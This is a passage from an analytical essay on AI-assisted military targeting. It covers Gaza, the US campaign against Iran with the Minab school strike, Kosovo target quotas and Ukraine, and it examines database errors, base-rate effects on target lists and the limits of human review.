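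That date also limits how much of the policy anyone can attribute to AI. Israel was bombing power targets in 2014 and again in November 2018, before it set up its AI-based targeting directorate in 2019. The sources say Gospel recommends private homes "among other things", but none is quoted as saying it picked the towers. One source did describe the automatic production of targets as a way to carry out the Dahiya doctrine, which dates from Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. The doctrine calls for overwhelming force against civilian and government infrastructure, so that the population presses armed groups to stop. Software may have made this existing policy easier to carry out on a large scale.

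Gospel's role is clearer for the homes, but a human decision also explains much of the growth in that list. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that the army used to approve a strike expected to kill up to five civilians in a private house only if a senior Hamas commander lived there. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members. Once the army dropped the rank requirement, the list of possible targets grew to tens of thousands, and the army needed something like Gospel to work through it.

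Suchman argues that the war changed the case for AI targeting from greater accuracy to faster destruction. Her evidence includes the army spokesperson's remark on 9 October 2023 that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". He was describing the bombing in general, so the remark is better evidence of what commanders wanted than of what the software could do. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia likewise concludes that the army used AI to expand and speed up targeting when it could have used it to refine its choices. Sylvia points out that a high cutoff for identifying militants would reduce the number of civilians killed by mistake. That is a good argument about the list of people, but no cutoff would remove a tower that the army wanted to destroy from the list of targets.

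### Missile sites, bridges and power stations in Iran

The American campaign against Iran began with a more conventional list. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, had by 6 April 2026 published target types that included command centres, Revolutionary Guard headquarters and intelligence sites, air defences, ballistic missile sites and warships. Most of these targets fit coercion by denial, as do the strikes on Iran's industrial base.

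A second set of targets appeared first in the president's threats. Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas passed in peacetime. In March, Donald Trump threatened to "obliterate" Iran's power plants if it did not fully open the strait, according to Local 10's *US Central Command leader says Iran campaign is 'ahead or on plan'* (2026). On 2 April he posted a video of a large bridge collapsing and wrote: "Bridges next, then Electric Power Plants!" Walker (2026), in *‘Bridges next, then Electric Power Plants!’ Trump threatens Iran’s infrastructure*, cites a Politico report that the Pentagon was by then running out of strategically important targets. That shortage can't be the whole reason for turning to infrastructure, because Trump had threatened the power plants almost two weeks earlier and had given the strait as the reason.

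The larger attacks on infrastructure came in July, after an interim ceasefire collapsed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *US strikes bridges and collapses a tower at a key port* (2026) describes strikes on road and rail bridges in the southern province of Hormozgan, on energy sites and on the port of Chabahar. Iran's energy ministry acknowledged attacks on power infrastructure for the first time and asked people in the south to use less electricity despite extreme heat. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 140* (2026) reports that US Central Command said it had struck military targets to degrade Iran's forces and hold Iran accountable for attacks on shipping. The article also cites Iranian media, which counted six bridges, a railway and an airport among the sites hit. Later in the month, residents of Khuzestan, also in the south, described rolling blackouts, according to The American Conservative.

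Striking the bridges could serve either kind of coercion. They carry traffic between Bandar Abbas, Iran's main port, and the interior. Cutting them could slow missiles on their way to the coast and also hold up goods for a country of 90 million people. If the aim was to stop military traffic, the choice of bridges would matter a great deal, as it had on the Seine in 1944. When The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the strikes, other routes out of Bandar Abbas were still open.

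Axios' *Trump vows to bomb Iran's bridges and power plants* (2026) reports that on 22 July Trump threatened to destroy one Iranian bridge or power plant each time Iran attacked a ship in the strait. Any bridge or power plant would satisfy this rule, and the number destroyed would depend on how many ships Iran attacked, with no estimate of how much damage would stop the attacks. US Central Command said that Iran had attacked more than 30 commercial vessels in the previous three months. At that rate, the rule would require destroying about ten bridges or power plants a month. Pape called this gradual form of punishment a risk strategy.

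The threat had not reopened the Strait of Hormuz by the end of the year. In November Trump was weighing a new round of extensive strikes, according to a New York Times report cited in The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026). In early December a CBS News headline, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*, showed that ships were still in danger. The threat may still have had some effect, since Iran might have attacked even more ships without it. But the strait was Iran's main source of leverage, and giving it up was a very large demand.

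The Maven Smart System had a documented role in the American campaign as a whole, but there is no good public evidence that it proposed the bridges or the power stations. President Trump set the rule of one bridge for one ship and announced it publicly. Maven's operators could presumably find the next bridge very quickly, but the decision to bomb bridges in exchange for ships would still have been his.

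### Ukraine's power grid and Russia's refineries

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations repeatedly since October 2022, often as winter approached. Russian officials say that the grid supplies Ukraine's arms industry, while Ukrainians see the strikes as an attempt to freeze civilians into surrender. A strike could affect both arms production and civilians, because the same substation may serve an arms factory and the flats next to it. The timing supports the Ukrainian view, since factories need electricity all year and households suffer most from losing it in the cold.

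Polls up to 2025 showed far more Ukrainians in favour of negotiations than in 2022, but most still rejected Russia's terms. The blackouts do not explain all of this change, because Ukraine had also lost many soldiers and some of its confidence in American support. Punishment is so hard to turn into surrender because people can want the war to end and still reject Russia's terms.

Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian oil refineries look more like the industrial web. They began on a large scale in 2024 and grew in the second half of 2025, when some Russian regions ran short of petrol and the government restricted exports. Russia normally makes far more diesel than it uses at home, so it can cut exports before its army goes without, and the first loss is likely to be money. President Volodymyr Zelensky has compared the refinery fires to sanctions, which suggests that reducing Russia's income is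 part of the aim. If planners want to stop tanks rather than reduce Russia's income, they have to show that the loss of fuel will reach the front as well as the export trade, as it did in Germany in 1944.

AI probably played a small part in choosing these targets, though its role is hard to see from outside. Refineries and power stations are large, do not move and appear on public maps, so neither side needed software to find them. Machine vision helps some drones steer at the end of their flight, after someone has chosen the target.

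### How a number replaced the aim in Kosovo

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces' violence against Albanians in Kosovo. Political leaders expected the bombing to last a few days, and the first plan had 51 targets, 35 of them air defences. Yugoslavia held out for 78 days.

At the end of the first week, Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had only about 100 approved targets. He pressed the staff for 5,000. They soon convinced him that Serbia did not contain that many legitimate aiming points, so he asked for 2,000, a goal that some planners mocked as "T2K". Allied governments argued over sensitive targets one at a time, and Clark later explained that he chose 2,000 because it was large enough to end the daily struggle over how many they would approve.

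The staff, though, came to treat reaching the number as a task in itself. Michael Short, the American general who commanded the air forces, and his planners had identified between 250 and 300 solid military targets for the kind of campaign they wanted to fight. Even if all of these went on the list, at least 1,700 of the 2,000 would have to come from somewhere else. Counting several aiming points at one large site as separate targets could close part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

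The aim gradually dropped out of target selection. Each day the staff could easily say how many targets they had prepared, but it was hard to say how far the bombing had reduced the violence in Kosovo, which early on was getting worse. Reviewers then concentrated on whether a target was acceptable, and sometimes its main merit was that the aiming point lay a safe distance from homes. One officer recalled that they had chosen targets only because someone had approved them. Short thought about half of the approved targets were of doubtful value and called the worst "stop signs and fire hydrants".

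NATO also attacked refineries, factories and bridges one or two at a time, not as whole target systems. John Jumper, the senior American airman in Europe, called this "campaign-by-target-list management". The master target file grew from 169 targets before the war to about 976 by the end, less than half the number Clark had asked for.

Clark and Short disagreed about the aims of the bombing. Clark wanted to hit the Yugoslav troops in Kosovo, because he believed that Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, could not do without them. Short thought that aircraft would rarely find dispersed tanks without an army on the ground to force them into the open, and wanted to bomb power plants and ministries in and around Belgrade. When Short called the special police headquarters in Belgrade the jewel in the crown, Clark answered that his own jewel was B-52s over Kosovo, and added, "My jeweler outranks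 yours." Both kinds of target went on the list, so the total could rise every day without anyone settling whether destroying a tank in Kosovo or a transformer in Belgrade was more likely to end the war.

Milosevic gave in to NATO's demands on 3 June, about a week after air strikes had left most of Serbia without electricity for days. Those strikes probably hurt civilians more than the army, which was more likely to have generators, so a supporter of punishment can count Kosovo as a success. But NATO had also begun to look ready for a ground invasion, and nobody can say with confidence which pressure mattered most. Short thought the bombing had achieved its objectives "to some extent by happenstance rather than by design".

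A quota can replace an aim without AI, as it did for Clark's staff. Modern software would remove the difficulty that kept them below 2,000 targets. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, the US Army corps that tested Maven had by 2024 set itself a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, enough to get through Clark's list in two hours. The same essay quotes the US Air Force's 1998 targeting guide, which describes the best analysis as "reasoned thought with facts and conclusions, not a checklist". By a former member's account, the Israeli directorate worked from such a checklist.

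Totals also dominate public reporting of the Iran war. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 targets struck, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. Nine days later the total had passed 13,000. The daily averages in the table are approximate because they are calculated from these rounded totals.

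| Date in 2026 | Total targets struck | Added since the previous count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | About 6,000 | About 6,000 | 460 |
| 28 March | More than 11,000 | About 5,000 | 310 |
| 6 April | More than 13,000 | About 2,000 | 220 |

The pace fell by about half. American forces may have destroyed most of what they wanted to destroy, run short of good targets, or needed longer to find the remaining ones. The stated aim was to dismantle the Iranian regime's "security apparatus". Judging progress towards that aim requires knowing how much of the apparatus was left, which a total of targets struck cannot show.

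### Launchers, radars and vehicles

For air forces, computer vision mostly finds objects with a recognisable shape, such as missile launchers, radars and vehicles. Losing them weakens the enemy at once, regardless of civilian morale or factory output, so these targets have little to do with Trenchard or the industrial web. On this view, a dispute about bombing cities and ball-bearing plants is the wrong history for such systems, and armies would learn more from the history of artillery spotting or air defence.

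This objection is largely right for lists of enemy forces. Planners still have to choose which forces to attack, as Clark and Short found, and estimate how quickly the enemy can replace its losses. But they don't have to predict how a frightened city will behave, because destroying forces weakens the enemy directly. The main risk is that an object identified as a launcher is something else.

Lists of buildings, homes and infrastructure are different, because a bank, a bridge or a power station is worth bombing only if its loss has some further effect. The old dispute was about what that effect would be. In Gaza, power targets alone, not counting homes, made up about half of the targets in the first five days. Lists also change during a war. NATO began with air defences and went on to state television, party offices and the electricity supply. The United States began with missile sites and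 headquarters, and by July it was bombing bridges. An air force may buy software to find radars and later use the same database and approval process for substations.

Some targets are hard to classify. The Israeli army can say that a militant's house belongs on the list of forces because it is trying to kill a fighter. But the bomb destroys a home, and according to +972 Magazine's sources, most of these houses had no military activity in them. It makes more sense to classify such a target by what the weapon will destroy. The staff would then have to explain why killing this person matters enough to destroy a house with a family in it. A bridge that tanks are crossing today needs less explanation than one the president has promised to destroy in return for a ship.

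It would also help if Central Command published one total for forces and another for buildings and infrastructure. In a single count, a launcher and a substation each add one. With separate totals, outsiders could see when a campaign moved from forces to buildings and infrastructure, and ask what the new targets were supposed to achieve.

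## Whether the target is what the list says it is

During the Second World War, bomber crews mostly missed factories whose location they knew, often by more than five miles in the raids that the Butt Report examined. A satellite-guided bomb now usually lands within about ten metres of its assigned coordinates, and a Tomahawk cruise missile is about as accurate after flying hundreds of miles. When such a weapon hits an embassy or a school, it has probably worked as designed, and the mistake is more likely to be in the record that listed the building as a military site.

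Target records contained errors before AI, and in the Korean War some listed targets did not exist. These errors matter more now that weapons are more accurate. A guided weapon lets an air force attack one building and leave its neighbour standing, so people's lives depend on someone identifying the right building.

### The embassy in Belgrade and the leaders in Iraq

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had nominated the site as a target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, which actually stood about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress in July that an officer had known the procurement agency's street address but not its position on the map, and had estimated the position from the house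 numbers on parallel streets.

Military staff then checked the site against databases of places to avoid. The databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, so nobody found a conflict. One intelligence officer doubted the location and phoned colleagues about it, but the bombing went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

The reviewers had several checks, but these relied on one another. If each check misses a wrong location one time in ten, three independent checks would all miss it one time in a thousand, but three checks against the same outdated database would still all miss it one time in ten.

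In Iraq in 2003, American forces struggled to locate the leaders they were trying to kill. Human Rights Watch's report *Off Target*, published that December, examined 50 American strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. Analysts had located the leaders largely by tracing their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about three hectares, which in a city can hold dozens of homes. The bomb would hit the chosen house, but the leader could be in any of the others, or somewhere else without the phone. The four strikes that Human Rights Watch investigated on the ground killed 42 civilians.

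### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American records still classified the building as a naval facility.

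An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this note, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the newspaper's findings. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies.

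The New York Times reported that the images behind the strike were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, when the school had already had its own wall for at least three years, so old images can explain only part of the mistake. An analyst looking for a school might have found one even in those images, but the database label was older still, and reviewers seem to have kept trusting it.

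Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases also contained notices that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the notices and approved the strikes. Two anonymous sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to have targets ready for the start of the war. American doctrine also provides for target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but vetting is optional and it remains unclear whether US Central Command used it.

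Another possible check was the no-strike list of protected sites. A Pentagon office for civilian protection had been updating it until Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the office's staff. But Wes Bryant, who worked there from 2024, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date.

*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day. Teachers heard that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at around 9:40 and called parents to pick up their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on the way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. The weapons hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed. Livingstone identifies the weapon that hit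 the school as a Tomahawk.

By evening doctors had at least 108 bodies, and within days state media were reporting 168 dead. Cohen cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in all. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Iranian officials speak of more than 175 children and teachers. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, spent months checking names and identified 157 of the dead. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168, which is the best estimate available because most of the people counted are named. The figure of 182 may come from mistaking a total of 168 for the number of children.

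The Pentagon has been slow to explain the strike. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and in July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published them since, so the public account depends on leaks. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

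### Analysts, commanders or Maven

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that people had made the mistake, citing former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. They said a fixed site such as the Minab compound goes onto a target list long before a war, after analysts have studied it and military lawyers have had a chance to object. Reviewers look at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, so AI had no obvious role in choosing a building already on file. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since the school turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings.

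Bloomberg's report of 19 September attributed more of the failure to Maven. Pentagon investigators cited faulty intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI, according to a Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

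The two reports are compatible. Albergotti's sources explained how the building got onto the list, while the investigators also asked why nobody took it off. The September report probably deserves more weight on the second question, because the investigators interviewed people involved in the strike.

Palantir's reply is reasonable about the database, since the company did not write the entry on Minab. Maven could have compared the entry with the analyst's note only if someone had connected Maven to the tool that held the note, and nobody has reported whether anyone had. But an officer who sees all of Maven's sources on a single map might easily assume that the software has checked them against one another. If Palantir was not responsible for that check, and some staff thought Central Command was not either, then nobody was responsible for it.

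The warnings that Cohen describes weaken the case for blaming the software, because a commander who read them would have known without Maven that the intelligence was out of date. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

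### How often the systems are wrong

One wrong entry does not show how reliable a list is. If only one in 200 of the first 13,000 targets in Iran had a false label, American forces would have hit 65 wrong places, but nobody has published such a rate. The available figures mostly concern recognising objects in pictures. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting at the front catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are under camouflage.

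The 2024 figures are out of date. The journalist Katrina Manson writes in her book *Project Maven* that the first models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10 per cent. The system had therefore improved a great deal by 2024 and has probably improved since. The DoD Office of Inspector General issued an evaluation of Maven's use at the Pentagon's satellite-intelligence agency in February 2026, but no newer accuracy figures appear to be public.

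A single accuracy figure also combines errors with very different consequences. A launcher survives if a model overlooks it, but people may die if the model labels their bus as a launcher. Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful strike, because a picture of a vehicle does not show who is inside or why they are there. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

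The best-known error rate for a list of people is the 10 per cent that +972 Magazine reported for Israel's Lavender system. The magazine's sources said that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about nine in ten belonged to Hamas members. The people wrongly marked included police officers, relatives of militants, and people who had the same name as a militant or were using his old phone. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked, about 3,700 were wrongly on the list.

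The true share may be higher. The army judged the sample by its own idea of who counted as a Hamas operative, and according to one source, the developers had included civil defence workers in the system's training data. Outsiders also cannot tell how carefully the checkers worked.

Lavender's 10 per cent and Maven's 60 per cent are not comparable, because Maven's figure is how often the software identified objects correctly in a test, while Lavender's is the share of people wrongly included on a finished list. Lavender's figure depends heavily on how rare militants are in the population.

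### Why an accurate test can produce a bad list

Suppose a system rates 1,000,000 adults, roughly the adult population of Gaza, of whom 30,000 are fighters. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented, and they describe a very good system.

- It flags 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters.
- It flags 9,700 of the 970,000 other people.
- The list has 36,700 names, and 9,700 of them, about 26 per cent, are wrong.

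This system classifies almost 99 per cent of the population correctly, but more than a quarter of the people on its list are not fighters. There are 32 other adults for every fighter, so even a small error rate among those adults puts thousands of them on the list. To reduce the share of non-fighters to 10 per cent while still identifying 27,000 fighters, the system could flag only 3,000 other adults, or about one in 320.

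Officers can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the cutoff score. The middle row of the table repeats the example, and the other two use invented rates for a higher and a lower cutoff.

| Cutoff | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Names on the list | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60%, or 18,000 | 0.1%, or 970 | 18,970 | 5% |
| Middle | 90%, or 27,000 | 1%, or 9,700 | 36,700 | 26% |
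| Low | 95%, or 28,500 | 3%, or 29,100 | 57,600 | 51% |

Lowering the cutoff from the middle one to the low one adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 other people to the list, or about 13 others for each extra fighter. A commander who wants more targets may see only that the list has grown by more than half.

The list also becomes less accurate as a war goes on, even if the software stays the same. If half of the fighters have died, the system flags 13,500 of the remaining 15,000, but it still flags about 9,700 other people, who now make up 42 per cent of the list. A sample from the first weeks of a war is therefore a poor guide to the list's accuracy a year later.

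Military staff could reduce these errors with a second test that uses different evidence. If the first system uses phone records, for example, staff could ask a source who knows the person. A second program that uses the same phone records would tend to make the same mistakes, much as the reviewers did in 1999.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In a study for Airwars, Shabibi examined whether civilians fared better once the US military had AI. The Pentagon introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson, and had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Airwars had records of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold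 Rise* (2026) gives the results. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate per strike, which a few especially deadly strikes could explain.

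The study cannot show that Maven caused either change. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. All of this could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The causes are even harder to separate because about nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules. The Pentagon has also not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so some of the 153 may not have involved it.

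The figures are some evidence against the claim that AI made targeting safer, since a large benefit should have reduced deaths per strike. But looser rules could have hidden a benefit. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Pentagon could test that claim by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same country and under the same rules.

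### Using AI to find civilians

AI could also find civilians whom people overlook. Sami Said, the Air Force general who reviewed the 2021 Kabul strike, found that the drone video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the missile hit, though a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to notice. The crew and the analysts were looking for a bomber. That expectation would not have affected software that searched only for children.

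Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation, worked out several such uses in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). A program could warn that people have walked into the area since planners estimated the likely harm, or that a drone has lost the original vehicle and is now following another. It could also recognise a red cross on a roof. For fixed targets, some specialists who spoke to the Los Angeles Times want software to compare each entry with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. In Minab, that check would have needed only public information.

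False alarms matter much less when checking a list of planned targets than when compiling a list of people to attack. Suppose that ten of 1,000 planned targets are really schools or clinics, and a program flags nine of them along with a tenth of the genuine military sites. Of its 108 alerts, 99 are false. At half an hour each, an analyst could check them all in 54 hours, which is little time for a campaign that planners have prepared for months. Developers can therefore make the program very sensitive, whereas a very sensitive program for identifying suspected fighters would put thousands of wrong names on the list.

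This approach has limits. A drone cannot see a family asleep indoors, and public maps of many war zones are poor. An enemy could also add a false school to a map to protect a headquarters, so an alert can only be a reason to check the target again. There is less time to do this for moving targets than for buildings.

Palantir has a commercial reason to promote these uses. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects the company's focus on civilian protection with the challenge it expects in a divided Washington. The pitch is hard to reconcile with the company's reply about Minab, because a program that protects civilians has to detect when the data about a building are wrong. It also has to delay the strike until someone has dealt with the alert. Commanders reportedly had warnings about their intelligence on Iran before the war began and approved the strikes anyway.

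## Human review of machine-made lists

Armies that use targeting systems say that a person approves every target. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September that this may not be enough to ensure human control. The answer depends on what the person knows and has time to do. People who trust a human staff to choose targets usually make five assumptions:

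1. Targets arrive slowly enough for someone to study them.
2. Whoever nominates a target can explain why it matters.
3. Different people make different mistakes, so one can catch another's.
4. Rivals will object to a weak plan.
5. Somebody answers for the choice.

The staffs of the 1940s met these conditions only in part, so it would be unfair to compare software with an ideal committee.

### Time to study each target

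The Economic Objectives Unit in London took 18 months to write its 285 reports on where to aim, about one every two days. According to Rostow, each report covered a plant's importance to its industry, the purpose of every building, how quickly the plant would probably recover, and the sections whose loss would hurt output longest. The US Army corps that tested Maven had a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a rate at which a staff would get through 285 targets in 17 minutes. Artificial Bureaucracy calculates that 20 people sharing the work would each have 72 seconds per decision.

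The table shows how review time and mistakes change with the pace. It assumes 20 people who do nothing but review, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, and an invented error rate of one target in 100.

| Pace | Wrong targets on the list | Review time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a year | One every two years | 800 hours |
| 100 a day | One a day | 96 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | Ten a day | Just under 10 minutes |
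| 1,000 an hour | Ten an hour | 72 seconds |

A staff that makes one mistake in two years can hold an inquiry into it. If it made ten mistakes a day, even reviewers who caught nine out of ten would miss one every day. The error rate would have to fall from one in 100 to one in 500,000 to return to one mistake in two years without producing fewer targets.

Software does not force anyone to review this fast. With 500 reviewers, an army could spend four hours on each of 1,000 targets a day. Reviewers run short of time when commanders cut staff or ask for more targets. Some targets also need little study. An officer may need only a minute to confirm that an object on screen is a missile launcher, but finding out who lives in a house takes much longer.

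The most disputed figure is the roughly 20 seconds that officers using Israel's Lavender system normally spent on each person before authorising a bombing, according to a source cited in *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (Abraham, 2024). Common Dreams quotes an officer called B., who said that staff at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake. Later they relied on it and checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from a voice. B. did this dozens of times a day and reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

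Reviewers who listen for a man's voice can catch some mistakes, such as a phone that a militant has given to his wife. But they can't tell by this check whether the man is the militant, his brother, a policeman or someone who shares his name. Lavender reportedly marked all three kinds of non-militant by mistake.

The army denies that its reviews are so cursory. Its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the definitions in international law, according to a statement in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think that the report of decisions within seconds was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. But they say this in a footnote that relies on one newspaper article. The army's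 rule and B.'s account could both be true, since the rule could require an examination without setting a minimum time. Evidence for the 20-second figure is still limited, because the outlets that repeat it all take it from +972 Magazine.

Officers could probably have reviewed all 37,000 names on the list, although a source in Israeli intelligence told Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". If 100 officers spent an hour on each name and worked eight hours a day, they would finish in about 46 days. The war was almost six months old when Abraham's report appeared. Such a review would have meant fewer strikes in the first weeks, which commanders may have been unwilling to accept.

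### Explaining why a target matters

The London economists had worked out their reasons for bombing ball bearings, but few airmen seem to have known them. Rostow calls the way the airmen talked about these raids "a tribute to effective salesmanship but not clear thinking". A plan can have good reasons that most of the people carrying it out do not know.

Files that people prepare by hand can also become hard to question. Jon Lindsay, a US Navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war, later studied how special operations forces chose targets in Iraq. Artificial Bureaucracy describes his findings. Staff had many ways to develop a target but few ways to check the quality of that work. Once they had put a target on a PowerPoint slide, they kept adding material to the file, and the work they had already done made them less willing to ask whether the person was an enemy.

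A target is even harder to question when a program gives only a score. Suppose an analyst nominates a house because a militant's phone has been there for three nights. A colleague can ask whether the militant still owns the phone. If the file contains only a score of 87 out of 100, the colleague doesn't know what to ask. Noah Sylvia of RUSI argues that analysts and commanders need to understand how a model arrived at a target and how certain it was. Unless the certainty is close to 100 per cent, he wants them to confirm the target with another kind of intelligence, such as an informant.

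Developers could make the software display its main reasons for listing a target, but this may help less than expected. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Designs that make people verify the output themselves work better. Even a sound explanation of why a man is probably a fighter does not show how his death would affect the war.

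### Shared mistakes

The wartime target selectors often shared the same mistakes. The committee in Washington assumed that German industry worked like American industry, and the economists in London visited British factories to learn about German ones. When the economists wanted to know how fast an army loses trucks, they questioned a "baffled" American supply colonel, who had never worked out the rate for his own army. Rostow also recalls that by 1944 people saw it as a mark of sophistication to believe that Germany had plenty of oil. Earlier predictions of a shortage had failed, so informed people distrusted new ones, which made it harder to win support for the oil campaign.

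A group of clever people does not automatically provide independent checks. Neither do several reviewers who use the same database, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed. But people who work separately at least make some different mistakes.

If 20 analysts share a list of 1,000 vehicles and one of them mistakes water tankers for fuel lorries, the mistake affects only that analyst's 50 vehicles, and someone may wonder why that part of the list has so many fuel lorries. A program that makes the same mistake makes it across all 1,000, so there is no other part of the list to compare. Software is easier to correct, because developers can fix a program once while a commander has to retrain people one by one, but somebody has to discover the mistake first. Sylvia found no sign that the Israeli army had a process for correcting its models while they were in use.

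### The value of objections

Many objections to bombing plans in the 1940s were self-interested. Some objectors were also promoting a single target of their own that they considered decisive. Arthur Harris called the supporters of attacks on oil the "oily boys".

Yet people who favored a rival plan had a reason to look for faults that the original planners would overlook. The economists examined the evidence for bombing railway yards so closely because they wanted to bomb something else. They could do so because they had access to the raw intelligence and did not depend on a single superior. When the headquarters of the US bomber force declined to promote their plan for bridges, one of them went to work in army intelligence, at the army's request. The army cared which plan would work better because its own soldiers would have to fight any German reinforcements that got through.

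The Allies also had a regular forum for disagreement, the Jockey Committee, which they set up in June 1943. Every week for 93 weeks, intelligence officers from both air forces met the commands that flew the missions and set priorities for the attack on German air power. But organised disagreement could delay action. By Rostow's account, the argument over railways held up the oil offensive for two months. Organised disagreement also did not ensure that every option reached Eisenhower, who never saw the full plan for bridges.

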